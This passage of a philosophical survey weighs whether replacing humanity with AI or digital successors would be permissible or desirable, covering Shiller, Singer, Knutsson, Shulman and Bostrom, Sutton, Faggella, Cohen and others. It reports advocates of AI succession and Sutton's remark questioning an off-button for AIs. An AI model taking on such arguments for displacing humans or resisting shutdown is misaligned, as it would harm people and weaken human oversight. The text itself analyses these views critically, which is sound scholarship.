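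The phrase "comparatively low cost" is also ambiguous. If it means low compared with the benefit, almost any sacrifice qualifies when trillions of lives are at stake, and the principle becomes very demanding. If it means low by ordinary standards, giving up the children one hoped for doesn't qualify. Shiller points out that the last humans needn't be lonely, because they would have their "artificial progeny". He compares the choice to the bioethicist Julian Savulescu's principle that parents should select the child who can expect the best life. But parents who follow Savulescu's principle still get a human child, and Shiller has to assume that most people would be nearly as happy with an artificial one.

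Shiller opposes forcing replacement on people and does not ask anyone to commit suicide. Humanity could end if one generation had only artificial children, or if each generation was much smaller than the last. People would keep the right to have natural children, and he leaves open whether it would be wrong to refuse to replace ourselves.

Shiller even allows that readers may treat the paper as a *reductio*, an argument that discredits its premises by leading to an unacceptable conclusion. He thinks the premise about artificial minds is the most reasonable one to reject, especially if we could never know whether they were conscious. He considers it extreme to reject the premise that we owe future generations more than a little. Readers could instead claim that humans have some value that nothing else could replace. Shiller can't see what this would be, apart from our being a product of nature,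 which seems an arbitrary thing to prize. Frick's view that humanity has final value offers a better answer, because a successor could have all our abilities and still not be the particular thing we cherish.

### Imperfection, improvement and diversity

Our imperfections may make our lives better. A climber who could fly, for example, would get little satisfaction from reaching a summit. Shiller agrees that obstacles can be valuable, but thinks it would be an extraordinary coincidence if evolution had given us exactly the right ones. Nobody feels lucky to be susceptible to cancer or teaches children to mismanage money so that they will appreciate solvency later. If some limitations do improve a life, designers could give the creatures they make only those, even if those include mortality, a tendency to gamble, or frequent failure to find love.

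This shows that human lives are probably not the best possible, but the designers of better lives could be blamed for the hardships they chose to include. A woman born with an illness usually has nobody to blame for it, whereas a creature designed to have a gambling problem could ask its makers why they hadn't chosen a gentler obstacle. It might not be satisfied to hear that they thought the problem would be good for it.

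We could also improve humans instead of replacing them. Shiller expects this to be harder than starting from scratch, since nobody designed our bodies to be easy to repair, and our traits depend on complicated interactions between genes and environment. Advances in medicine may prove him wrong. He adds that even perfected humans would need food, space and farmland, so the same planet could support more artificial creatures. But this counts against human bodies more than human minds. Uploaded minds wouldn't need farmland either, and they would keep human memories and attachments, though perhaps also human vices.

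The last objection Shiller considers is that humans make the world more diverse. We don't think we should get rid of gorillas and blue whales to make room for beings with better lives. Shiller replies that artificial creatures could differ from each other far more than humans do, and that it may be unfair to create people with worse lives for the sake of variety. He also suggests that a compact artificial population could return much of the Earth to nature. That suggestion fits badly with a footnote in which he finds it about as plausible that we should end all animal life, partly to prevent the suffering of wild animals.

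His final reply, that we could keep a "token number" of humans in small communities, concedes a lot. If ten million people are enough and the Earth could support ten billion, preserving humanity would take only 0.1 percent of the resources. The argument then supports a much smaller humanity rather than its extinction.

### Are people replaceable?

Shiller doesn't want anyone to be killed, but a theory on which only total well-being matters has trouble ruling it out. Peter Singer raised a smaller version of this problem in *Practical Ethics* (1979). He called a being *replaceable* if it can be permissible to kill it painlessly, provided that we create another whose life will contain at least as much good as the rest of the first one's would have. Singer thought that animals that are not self-conscious are replaceable, and later said the same of newborn babies. He denied that persons, who are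 self-conscious and to some degree rational, are replaceable. McMahan (2025) argues in *Are animals – and persons – morally “replaceable”?* that Singer was not entitled to this exception.

Singer was then a preference utilitarian, so he thought killing people was wrong mainly because it frustrated their desire to go on living. The legal philosopher Herbert Hart asked why new desires could not outweigh that one. If we kill a man who wants to live and create another who wants to live just as much, the same amount of desire is satisfied as before.

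Singer answered that creating a desire is like taking on a debt, and satisfying the desire only repays it. We don't make ourselves thirsty just because there is plenty of water to drink. So the satisfied desires of a new person can't make up for the frustrated desire of someone we have killed.

McMahan objects that if satisfying a desire only brings us back to zero, satisfied desires can't make anyone's life good. It would then be wrong to have children, since some of their desires will always go unsatisfied. Singer tried to avoid this by saying that pleasure, love and knowledge are valuable whether or not anyone already wants them. But these goods justify having children only if they can outweigh frustrated desires. If they can, enough of them in new lives can outweigh one person's desire to live.

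Singer also appealed to the non-identity problem. McMahan accepts that creating someone who will live to 80, instead of someone else who would live to 60, may matter as much as giving a 60-year-old another twenty years. But it's hard to believe that creating someone who will live for 60 years matters as much as saving a 20-year-old who will then live to 80, although both cases involve sixty years of life. Couples who wait to conceive are choosing which child to have, which is quite different from killing one person and creating another.

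McMahan himself thinks the strength of our interest in living depends on how good our future would be and how closely our present mind is connected to it. An adult's interest is much stronger than a newborn's. McMahan also gives more weight to existing interests than to the good of creating someone new. This rules out killing one person to create one happier person, but not killing one to create a great many. If one person's interest in living counts for as much as creating a million happy people, creating two million would justify the killing.

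McMahan therefore rejects utilitarianism and accepts a constraint against killing people who have done nothing to make themselves liable to be killed. He doesn't think the constraint is absolute, but he expects that nothing will override it in practice. His confidence is more plausible for ordinary killings than for a choice that would create trillions of happy successors.

In *The world destruction argument*, Knutsson (2019) describes a case called Suboptimal Earth, in which someone can painlessly kill all humans and replace them with other beings, perhaps sentient machines, whose total well-being will be slightly greater. Under traditional utilitarianism, an act is right if no available alternative would lead to more total well-being, so killing and replacing them would be right, even if the Earth had become a paradise without any suffering.

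Critics of negative utilitarianism, which aims only to minimise suffering, often object that it would approve of destroying the world. Knutsson argues that traditional utilitarians are at least as vulnerable to this kind of objection, but isn't recommending that humanity be replaced.

Utilitarians could reply that killing everyone would almost never be the best option. Suppose that humans produce 10 units of well-being a year, and that successors would produce 100 a year for a million years but can't start until the humans are gone. Waiting 80 years for the last humans to die naturally would lose 90 units a year, or 7,200 in total. The successors' future is worth 100 million units, so if violence added even a 1 percent risk of losing it, the expected loss would be a million units. A utilitarian should therefore wait. But this reply protects present people only because killing them is risky.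 If somebody could reduce the added risk to less than about 1 in 14,000, the killing would be right by the same reasoning.

Some utilitarians say we should train ourselves never to consider such acts, because people with firm rules usually do more good. Knutsson answers that such acts would still be right under utilitarianism, and that it might be best for at least a few people, such as a president or dictator, to be prepared to carry them out.

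One could also argue that replacement would not be so terrible. Knutsson quotes the utilitarian Torbjörn Tännsjö, who imagines a night sky in which every light is a "blissful robot" and thinks that we should step down for such beings. Tännsjö may well have a peaceful handover in mind, but the picture is unconvincing as a defence of killing. Hardly anyone thinks that a police officer may shoot someone to make room for a happier person, even though we accept that the officer may shoot someone to prevent a murder.

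### Replacement without violence

A constraint against killing still allows people to choose not to have children. By Finneron-Burns's argument, humanity would wrong nobody if everyone freely made that choice.

But free choice probably wouldn't end humanity. Suppose 99 percent of eight billion people have only artificial children, while the other 1 percent have three natural children per couple and their descendants do the same. This second group would grow by half each generation, from 80 million to more than ten billion after twelve generations. Shiller wants extinction and also wants to let people have natural children, and he could get both only if practically everyone agreed with him.

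Economic pressure could also cause extinction without violence. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) point out in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that digital minds would be very quick to copy. Companies might keep copying them until wages fell to the cost of running one, which could be too little to keep a human alive. Humans who could no longer afford food or children would disappear without anyone attacking them, but it would be strange to call that voluntary. To be protected from unwanted replacement, people therefore need some claim to land or income as well as a right not to be killed.

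### Sharing instead of replacing

Shulman and Bostrom think that humans and digital minds could both do very well. They expect that some digital minds would be *super-beneficiaries*, beings superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. The philosopher Robert Nozick had called such beings utility monsters and used them to argue against utilitarianism, which seems to require sacrificing everyone else to the monster.

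Digital minds could be this efficient partly because they would take few resources to run, and would not need housing or get ill. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life. Digital minds might also be capable of more intense pleasure than we are. Evolution may have made our worst pains more intense than our best pleasures, because a few moments in a fire can prevent an animal from ever reproducing again, while no single meal matters nearly that much. A designer could make a digital mind's pleasures as intense as our worst pains.

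Some of the other routes depend on which theory of well-being is right. If well-being is getting what you want, designers could create many minds that only want someone to press a certain red button once. The theory implies that each of these minds would have very high well-being after a single press, which is perhaps a reason to doubt it.

Shulman and Bostrom compare three ways to divide resources:

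| Policy | Humans | Super-beneficiaries | On the total view | From an ordinary human point of view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0% | Far worse than B | Best |
| B | 0% | 100% | Best | Disastrous |
| C | 0.01% | 99.99% | About 99.99% as good as B | Perhaps 90% as good as A, or better |

Policy C can be good for humans because digital minds might make the economy vastly larger. If the economy grew a millionfold, 0.01 percent of it would be a hundred times everything the world produces today. Someone who can't decide between the total view and a special concern for humans has a good reason to choose C, because it does nearly as well as possible by both standards.

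The figure of 90 percent assumes that people would have almost everything they could want at a hundred times today's wealth. This may well be true, but it is a guess about human nature. If every tenfold increase in wealth improved human life by the same amount, a millionfold increase would bring six such improvements under A but only two under C. The figure also assumes that the economy grows a millionfold. If it grew only a thousandfold, 0.01 percent of it would be a tenth of what humans have now.

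### When sharing fails

A strict maximiser would still choose B, because C is slightly worse. Hong (2024), in *Group prioritarianism*, shows that this problem extends beyond the total view. He assumes that the resources for one happy human could support ten super-beneficiaries, each with a hundred times as much well-being. On most purely welfare-based theories, replacing the human with the ten improves the world. If each replacement is an improvement, we should continue until no humans are left.

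Giving extra weight to the worse off does not prevent this. If we add up the square roots of everyone's well-being, a human with a well-being of 1 contributes 1, while ten super-beneficiaries with a well-being of 100 each contribute 10 × √100 = 100 in total. Strong person-affecting views avoid this result, but only by making most populations impossible to compare.

Hong's solution is to care about the welfare of groups as well as individuals. He gives the example of a mall that would benefit a thousand people a little but destroy the last habitat of the polar bears. It seems wrong to build it even if total welfare would rise. As a rough illustration, if we add up the square roots of each group's total welfare, the division that maximizes the sum under Hong's figures gives humans about 0.1 percent of resources, ten times their share under policy C. But this result depends on what counts as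 a group. If there were a thousand designs of digital mind and each counted as a separate group, the human share would fall to about one millionth.

Ordinary political principles could also undo the bargain. If the economy grew a hundredfold and there were a thousand digital minds for every human, an equal basic income would be about a tenth of today's average income. Distributing money according to how much good it does would be worse for humans, since the same sum might buy a year of life for a digital mind and a day for a human. In a democracy with one vote per mind, digital minds would control taxes and property laws.

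Shulman and Bostrom suggest asking what we would do if humans could multiply as fast as digital minds. If people could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, we would probably limit births or make parents pay a deposit. If people could copy themselves, we might make them share one vote with their copies. Similar rules for digital minds would not obviously be unfair.

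The agreement would also have to last. With even a 0.1 percent chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 37 percent chance of surviving a thousand years. We could design digital minds that want to keep it, but we would be uneasy about parents who edited an embryo's genes to make the child respect their property. *Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'* notes that the two cases may differ because nobody can create a digital mind without shaping its preferences in some way. That makes it less objectionable to choose preferences that suit us, but later designers might not choose the same ones.

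### Inevitable, permissible or desirable?

Some people in the technology industry now argue openly for artificial successors. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes an invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. Its organiser, the AI market researcher Daniel Faggella, wants to build a "worthy successor" to humanity. Attendees came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and think tanks that influence the US government. Not all of them wanted humans to disappear, and some hoped to merge with machines instead. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier, a critic of the movement, says in Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* that its believers are few but hold positions "of great influence".

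The case for replacing humanity mixes the claims that replacement is inevitable, permissible, and desirable. None follows from the others. For example, the death of the sun is inevitable but not desirable, and a couple's decision to have no children can be permissible without making the world better.

Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, in 2025, argues that AI, or humans enhanced by AI, will inevitably succeed humanity. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he based this on four premises: humanity has no unified view of how to run the world, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time.

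These steps don't show that humans will disappear. Chimpanzees still exist, even though we have far more power than they do. The lack of a unified view is also a weaker obstacle than Sutton suggests, since governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer while disagreeing about much else. Patel accepted all four steps and still thought we should try to influence what kind of succession we get. If nothing could be done about succession, there would be no point in discussing whether to welcome it.

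Sutton does welcome it, although he told Patel that the outcome could be good or bad. In *The future of AI*, a talk from February 2026, he proposed that we greet AI with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". In Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, he compares AIs to children and asks whether parents would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. When the interviewer asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, he replied that he didn't think there was "anything sacred about human DNA". But one can oppose the murder of eight billion people without believing that their DNA is sacred, and parents who don't want an off button for their child would still try to stop that child from killing the neighbours.

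Faggella argues more directly that replacement is desirable. At the symposium he compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it. If AI could carry the flame further and have experiences more blissful than any of ours, he asked, shouldn't we let it? His written definition of an ideal successor is less careful, because it treats moral value as a consequence of other traits. TechTarget's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans* reports that this successor would surpass all of humanity in capability, intelligence and ability to survive, and "subsequently" in moral value. But moral value doesn't follow from the other three, as the paperclip machine shows.

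Others set stricter conditions. *Should The Future Be Human?* treats AI successors as more acceptable if they are distinct individuals with consciousness, art and curiosity. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, a guest on Faggella's podcast, The Trajectory, thinks of a worthy successor as a wiser civilisation that uses AI to think more clearly, rather than a being that replaces us.

Vox's reporter objects that value is always value *to* someone, and that "we're valuable to us". This is a fair answer to people who claim to speak for the universe, because the universe has no values of its own. But blissful machines would be valuable to themselves, so the objection can't show that their future would be worse than ours. It does show that humans have something to lose, which is easy to forget in discussions of cosmic evolution. One AI company researcher at the symposium said it would be all right if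 no humans survived, because the machines had learned from human writing and so the human spirit would live on in them. Even if it did, the people who died would not benefit.

Arguments that replacing humanity would be permissible usually depend on consent. Sutton told Patel that change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people", which is hard to reconcile with his claim that succession is inevitable, because if nobody can stop it, it will also happen to people who object. A biologist at the symposium expected that only a select group of humans would make it through a merger with AI, but didn't explain what the rest would have agreed to. For replacement to be voluntary, people who refuse must keep enough land, income and political power to go on raising human children, and as long as some of them do, humanity hasn't been replaced.

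## May we prefer our own kind to a better successor?

Someone can agree that a successor would live better than we do and still want humans to continue. Similarly, a father can know that the girl next door is more gifted than his daughter and still care more about his daughter. But many people have favoured their own race or sex, and that was wrong. There are three main arguments that favouring humans is more like the father's preference. The first appeals to loyalty to our own side, the second to a reason to keep valuable things that already exist, and the third to a comparison with love for our families.

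### Loyalty to our own side

Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, explains and defends the best-known argument from loyalty, which comes from Bernard Williams's essay "The Human Prejudice". It runs roughly as follows:

1. The universe has no point of view, so things can matter only *to* someone.
2. People who think that rationality or sentience is what counts, and not being human, are therefore also relying on what matters to us.
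3. Being human matters to us too, and most of us treat it as a reason in its own right.
4. So a preference for humans needs no deeper justification than a preference for rational or sentient beings.

Williams calls his opponents *personists*, because they value the traits that make someone a person rather than belonging to a particular species. A personist might say that language is simply better than anything an insect can do. Williams would answer that it is better from our point of view, and that we probably value it so highly because we happen to have it.

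Williams then imagines the arrival of aliens who are wiser and morally better than we are. They conclude that the universe would improve if they painlessly removed our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities, or removed us altogether. Williams suspects that personists would have to collaborate, since by their own standards any urge to resist might be one more self-serving prejudice. Everyone else could resist out of loyalty to the species, much as a small nation resists being absorbed by a powerful one. Williams thought the only question left to ask would be "Which side are you on?", according to Speaking of Research's *Gorgons Visit Earth* (2011).

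Peter Singer answered that he would be on the side that does what is right. He thinks it far-fetched that a fair and well-informed judge would ever find our removal necessary to prevent much greater misery, but he thinks we should accept it if it were. Singer regards a preference for humans as *speciesism*, which he defines, as quoted in Cushing's *Against “Humanism”*, as a bias towards the interests of one's own species and against those of others. He considers it wrong in the same way as racism. The philosopher Bonnie Steinbock replied that we treat animals differently because they really do differ from us in ways that matter, not because they have fur and feathers. That reply doesn't justify preferring humans to a successor that equals or surpasses us in all those ways. Williams's argument still works in that case, because he never claimed that humans were superior.

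Williams also saw a difference between favouring humans and racism. Racists usually either discriminate without putting it into words or invent supporting reasons, such as a supposed lack of intelligence. People can openly give "It's a human being" as a reason, and it seems to need no such support. Julian Savulescu objects that this is an accident of history, because racists could simply say that race matters to them. Grau replies that Williams was describing how these attitudes actually work, and that Williams admitted the difference doesn't prove that favouring humans is not a prejudice.

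Savulescu still has a point, because if an openly held attachment needed no further defence, a frank racist could defend his racism the same way. Whether loyalty is acceptable seems to depend largely on what it leads people to do to outsiders. Keeping a dying language alive is admirable, but driving out neighbours who speak another one is disgraceful. Likewise, loyalty to humans is a much better reason to resist invaders than to destroy conscious machines that are doing us no harm.

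Savulescu's other main objection is that species membership is arbitrary, since it only means having certain chromosomes or being able to interbreed. If we discovered that half the people we know are made of silicon, we would hardly love them any less. Grau answers that Williams meant "human being" in the everyday sense, not the biologist's, and that our silicon friends would obviously count as human in that sense. This is a good answer, but it makes the defence less useful against successors. If silicon people can be "us" because they share our lives, so can uploads who remember being our neighbours, and perhaps artificial minds who grew up in human families.

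In the end, Savulescu accepts that we might have reason to create "such vastly superior lives, rather than continue the human line". He adds that people could still resist the aliens out of self-interest. Grau objects that this changes the subject, because Williams was asking whether resistance could be *morally* justified.

The philosopher Nicholas Agar gives a different reason for preferring our own kind. Philosophical Disquisitions (2011) quotes the central claim of his book *Humanity's End*, that members of one species can properly value experiences and ways of living that may lack value for members of another. He concludes that we have reason to avoid *radical* enhancement, which would take our abilities far beyond their present limits, because we could lose much of what we rightly value now. A drug that took a few tenths of a second off a sprinter's time might not be radical, but changes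 that let people run like cheetahs would be, and running a marathon would then be no more of an achievement than walking to the shops. Agar also warns that a radically longer life might lack some of our most valuable experiences.

Before the change, Agar's argument gives us a reason that the changed beings would not share. They would have their own experiences to value, and might miss marathons no more than adults miss hide-and-seek. If none of their experiences had value for us, *r* would be 0 from our point of view, but Agar speaks only of certain experiences. It is hard to believe that friendship or relief from pain would stop mattering to us because a different kind of creature experienced them.

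### Keeping what already exists

The political philosopher Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, defends a bias in favour of keeping valuable things, even when we could replace them with something more valuable. His argument is about value in general:

1. Some existing things are valuable for their own sake.
2. Someone who would destroy such a thing whenever a slightly better one could replace it treats it as a mere container for value.
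3. That is the wrong way to treat something valuable for its own sake.
4. So we have a reason to keep it, even at some cost in total value.

Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, illustrate this with Michelangelo's *David*. Suppose he had carved the statue from a unique block of material, and could have broken the statue up to make an even more beautiful *Eve*. On Cohen's view, we should keep *David*. Cohen also thought that things can be valuable because of their relation to a particular person. A woman may keep her wedding dress although she could buy a finer one. He believed humans have both kinds of value, because we are valuable creatures and because we are *us*. He even wanted to keep some of our faults, such as envy, as part of what we are.

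This defence doesn't assume that evolution gave us an ideal nature. If we had evolved differently, that other nature would have been worth keeping instead.

Critics have offered a simpler explanation of Cohen's examples. Philosophy, et cetera (2008) accepts that we wouldn't swap the people we love for better ones, but attributes this to personal attachment, not to a general principle. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, also appeals to attachment, but thinks it gives us a reason to keep things, because breaking an attachment is painful. If attachment is the whole explanation, the reason to keep humanity is only as strong as people's attachment to it. That reason would be very strong today, but would disappear if the last generation were content to hand over to machines.

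It is also unclear which existing thing Cohen's principle protects. Pugh and colleagues point out that future humans do not exist yet, so they cannot be conserved. Everyone alive now could live out their lives during a peaceful replacement. To condemn that replacement, we have to treat humanity itself as the existing thing, as Frick does. This seems reasonable, because a college can be worth preserving even though all its present members will die.

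Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, raises a harder problem. Cohen's principle protects whatever exists now, so after a replacement it protects the replacement. Suppose machines have taken our place and, a century later, could bring humans back from frozen embryos, but only by dismantling themselves. The principle would give them a reason to preserve themselves but none to restore us. Nebel suggests that we should preserve a valuable thing because surviving is good *for that thing*. This works well for a person, who is usually worse off if she dies early, but less well for humanity, unless something can be good for humanity without being good for any human.

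Cohen thought a large enough gain could outweigh the reason to keep existing things, although we should still regret what we lose. He also held that justice always overrides this reason, so it couldn't justify keeping humans in power by enslaving the machines.

### The family comparison

Nina Panickssery, an AI researcher, opposes replacing humanity with AI. She argues that we may prefer our own kind for the same reason that we may prefer our relatives to strangers with better qualities. She would not kill or sterilise her family so that smarter, kinder and happier people could take their place, and she thinks that enthusiasts for AI succession ask us to ignore this preference. She doesn't claim that value requires human bodies, and concedes that such a claim would be hard to justify.

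The biblical story of Job supports part of the comparison. Nebel (2015) recalls in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* that God lets Satan kill Job's children and later gives him ten more. Job has reason to wish the first children had lived, however delightful the new ones are.

But killing and sterilising people is wrong whether or not they are our relatives. Nebel describes a case in which you can save two drowning strangers only by taking a lifebuoy from your mother, who will then drown. You should leave it with her, but loyalty is only part of the reason, since you probably shouldn't take a stranger's lifebuoy either. To test loyalty alone, suppose a spare lifebuoy on the beach can save either your mother or the two strangers. Many people would still save their mother, and few others would blame them.

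In the equivalent case for humanity, nobody gets hurt. Suppose an island could support either our grandchildren or a larger number of happier machines, and neither group exists yet. It seems permissible to prefer our grandchildren. The comparison therefore still supports Panickssery, though less strongly than her own example suggests.

The comparison with loving our family becomes weaker as the family gets larger. We love our relatives because we have shared our lives with them, which isn't true of eight billion strangers, let alone people in the year 3000. Panickssery says that biology hardwired the preference for her own kind into her, but biology also gave us an urge to hurt our rivals, which we try to suppress. She could reply that most people still approve of loving their families after thinking about it, while few approve of cruelty. That is a better defence than biology, but it must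 also allow for people who, after careful thought, come to love someone unrelated to them. Adoptive parents do this, and Sutton already talks about AIs as our children.

### If we were already uploads

Perhaps we prefer human life only because we are used to it. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a survey in which Californian electricity customers chose between six combinations of price and reliability. Among customers with very reliable service, 60.2 percent chose what they already had, and 5.7 percent chose the cheaper, less reliable service that a second group had. In that second group, 58.3 percent chose their own service and 5.8 percent chose the more reliable one. This looks like *status quo bias*, an irrational preference for things as they are.

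Bostrom and Ord propose a test for status quo bias. If someone thinks that raising a quantity such as human intelligence would be bad, we can ask whether lowering it would be good. If they say that lowering it would also be bad, they need to explain why the present level is better than the levels on either side. That would usually be quite a coincidence, so if they have no explanation, we should suspect bias.

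Uploading doesn't fit the test exactly, because it isn't a small step along a scale with an obvious opposite. But we can reverse the starting point. Suppose humanity uploaded a thousand years ago, and the uploads are conscious and have marriages, music and cities. A safe procedure could now give each of them a biological body. They would feel real rain and give birth to children, but they would also have back pain and die at about 85. Most of them would probably refuse. If we would also refuse to upload, the life we prefer depends on where we start.

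Whether this is irrational depends on why we refuse. Someone who thinks biological life is better has to say that the uploads are making a mistake. If she can't believe that, she should suspect she is biased. Someone who worries that uploading would kill us, or leave copies that feel nothing, has a better answer, because Bostrom and Ord accept that the risks and burdens of changing can justify keeping things as they are. But this objection wouldn't apply if we knew we would survive the procedure and remain conscious.

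Someone who appeals to loyalty, to Cohen's principle or to family can consistently refuse to change in both cases, because in the reversed case "our own kind" are uploads and the existing way of life is theirs. Nebel argues that Cohen's principle can therefore pass the test, although the reasons for changing may still be stronger. The test counts against the claim that human life is better, but not against preferring it because it is ours. Anyone who prefers it for that reason has to admit that the uploads could say the same about their own lives.

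Bostrom and Ord also have a stronger version, the Double Reversal Test. In it, a poison in the water is about to lower everyone's intelligence, but a permanent gene therapy can raise it by the same amount. Surely we should use the therapy. Years later the poison starts to disappear, so people will become cleverer than they ever were. Poisoning the water again to prevent this would be absurd, which suggests the therapy would have been good even without the poison.

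Suppose a plague makes human bodies uninhabitable, so everyone uploads. Two centuries later the plague is gone, and the uploads decide not to return to bodies. Their decision doesn't show that they should have uploaded without the plague, because they have had two hundred years to become attached to a new way of life. In Bostrom and Ord's thought experiment, the poison hid the effects of the intelligence-enhancing therapy, so nobody had grown used to being cleverer. *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement* (2016) argues more generally that the original reversal test is useful in fewer situations than Bostrom and Ord thought.

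### How far the defences reach

The arguments from loyalty and family show more clearly that we may prefer humans than that we must. A man who gave the spare lifebuoy to the two strangers instead of his mother might seem cold, but it is hard to say that our love for our own mothers obliges him to save his. Cohen's principle is more demanding, because if humanity is valuable for its own sake, everyone has some reason to keep it, even people who feel no attachment to it. That reason could still be outweighed by a stronger reason to replace humanity.

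This affects what we can say to people who identify with the successors. Williams thought a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation from her existing motives, including her loyalties and projects, could lead her to decide to do it. Someone who cares about minds in general, and would still do so however carefully she thought about it, might therefore have no reason to take humanity's side. We could still object if she imposed her choice on the rest of us, because loyalty to machines doesn't justify taking away other people's chance to have grandchildren, any more than loyalty to humanity justifies torturing machines.

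All these defences are weaker against slow change than against sudden replacement. Cohen wanted his Oxford college, All Souls, to keep its identity, but not to stay exactly the same. Pugh and colleagues note that electricity and plumbing improved the college without threatening its identity, whereas a glass tower in the middle of the main quad would be an intrusion. They add that humans have also changed without losing what is valuable about them. Average IQ scores, for example, have risen over several generations. Some enhancements even conserve what we have, such as a drug that prevents age-related hearing and memory loss.

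Panickssery accepts extremely gradual change if each generation comes from the last and endorses what is happening. She contrasts chimpanzees evolving into humans with an imagined case in which chimpanzees raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become wise and kind, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet. She might even accept uploads of her family whose descendants evolved inside a computer, if every life along the way was real. So the "kind" she wants to preserve is a line of descendants, which need not stay biological. Agar's argument could count against the total change, though perhaps no single generation would lose much that it valued.

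If humans are doomed whatever we do, a preference for humans gives no reason to prefer an empty universe. It can still rule out hastening our extinction, and it may affect which successor we choose. Cohen's principle would favour one that kept our languages and music alive. Panickssery agrees that it would be worth trying to build a worthy successor if extinction were nearly inevitable. Pugh and colleagues think that if the species could survive only by changing its nature, preserving the species would matter more than preserving its present characteristics.

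### What partiality does to r

Suppose that, judged impartially, a successor's future would be 20 percent better than a human one, so *r* is 1.2. A person who favours humans might count each unit of human good *w* times. For that person

r = 1.2 / w

A successor could favour its own kind in the same way. The weights in the table are only illustrations.

| Who is judging | Weight on humans | Weight on successors | *r* |
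|---|---|---|---|
| Someone impartial | 1 | 1 | 1.2 |
| A human who favours humans | 2 | 1 | 0.6 |
| A human who also feels some loyalty to the successors | 2 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| A successor who favours successors | 1 | 2 | 2.4 |

All four judges can agree about how well everyone would live and still disagree about whether to build the colony of artificial minds. It was worth building only if *r* was above about 0.71, so the second judge would refuse and the other three would go ahead.

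Williams doubted that anyone could be the impartial judge. He thought an observer who took on all the world's suffering would find it unbearable and want to annihilate the planet. Singer and Savulescu replied that this would follow only if the observer ignored happiness. Grau answers that anyone remotely like us would be too tormented for the happiness to be much consolation. But the first row only requires counting a good life equally whoever lives it, which nobody has to feel the whole world's pain to do. Humans and successors who had to share a planet would need some such starting point, because neither would accept the other's weights.

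Partiality toward humans can make *r* very small, but if the successors' lives are good, no finite weight on human lives makes it zero. A woman who saves her own son before a stranger's doesn't think the other boy's life is worthless. We would have to give the uploads' good no weight to agree with Finneron-Burns that a world of uploads is no better than extinction, and that goes far beyond preferring humans.

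We can estimate how much weight someone gives to human good from the choices they would make. Suppose a woman would accept certain replacement by these successors only once humanity's chance of survival had fallen to 5 percent. She is treating *r* as 0.05, so she counts one unit of human good as much as 24 units of theirs, which is a very strong preference for people she will mostly never meet. When the gap is larger, as in the earlier example where *r* was 6.4 on the total view, even doubling the weight on humans leaves *r* at 3.2. She would refuse to build the colony only if she gave human good about nine times the weight of theirs.

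Loyalty may also fade with distance in time. Suppose the next few generations contain a tenth of the value of the human future, and we count their good three times over but are impartial about everyone later. The human future is then worth 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 = 1.2 times its impartial value, and *r* falls only from 1.2 to 1. A preference for people we can imagine as our grandchildren makes little difference if most of the future's value lies thousands of years away. To refuse the colony, we would have to favour those distant people too, because they were human.

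## What if we cannot tell whether a successor's life has value?

So far we have chosen values of *r* as if we knew how successors would live. In practice we may have to choose a successor, possibly in a hurry, without knowing whether it feels anything. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, imagine that climate change or a series of incurable viruses is slowly making the Earth uninhabitable for humans, and that nobody can stop it or move people to another planet. They propose that humanity then build robots to succeed it.

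### Successors as insurance

Their model is Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, in which a mother wants a robot to imitate her seriously ill daughter so well that it can take the girl's place if she dies. The plan has roughly four steps:

1. People build humanoid robots that can learn from their surroundings.
2. A machine-learning system chooses which traits all the robots should have, such as an aversion to harming others, and which people to copy.
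3. Some robots learn to imitate those people from records of their memories, habits and character. Others start from an average human psychology.
4. The robots take over as humans die out. They preserve our knowledge and perhaps try to restart sentient life, either from chemicals or by speeding up the evolution of simple organisms.

Lavazza and Vilaça would have an algorithm choose the traits because they doubt that the world's people could agree on them in time. But someone still has to define a flourishing society for the algorithm. An algorithm trained to prioritize order would choose different people to copy than one trained to prioritize art.

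They expect that the robots would probably not be conscious, and so would preserve only part of humanity's value. The robots could still behave well, as Klara does when she gives up one of her components to help the girl, and they might eventually bring back creatures that can feel. A 10 percent chance of restoring a future as good as ours would alone give them an *r* of 0.1.

The philosopher Walter Glannon asked whether creating such beings could produce any value, and whether beings with silicon brains would be categorically different from us. Lavazza and Vilaça replied that robots without feelings could still help create beings that have feelings. They also cited an experiment in which ChatGPT-4 filled in personality questionnaires and played games of trust and cooperation much as randomly chosen people do. This is weak evidence of an inner life, because we should expect a system trained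 on human writing to answer like a human whether or not it feels anything.

Erler (2024), in *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, doubts that a world without experience would be worth much. He asks how many of us would want extra years of life as a kind of sleepwalker, who might write a great novel or master the piano without being aware of it. Few people would, but that shows only that such a life is worth little to the person living it. The novel might still have some value. Erler therefore also imagines a world with only unconscious machines, which keep advancing science and art. It is hard to see much value in that world either, although someone who values knowledge for its own sake might see a little.

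Erler's other worry is that the plan means accepting extinction too quickly, and that the money might do more good if we spent it on survival. Suppose there is a 10 percent risk of extinction, and the same budget could either cut it to 9 percent or pay for successors. Prevention adds 0.01 to the expected value of the future and successors add 0.1*r*, so paying for successors is better only if *r* is above 0.1. Having successors ready could also make people careless about extinction. If that raised the risk from 10 to 12 percent, *r* would have to be above about 0.17 for the plan to do any net good.

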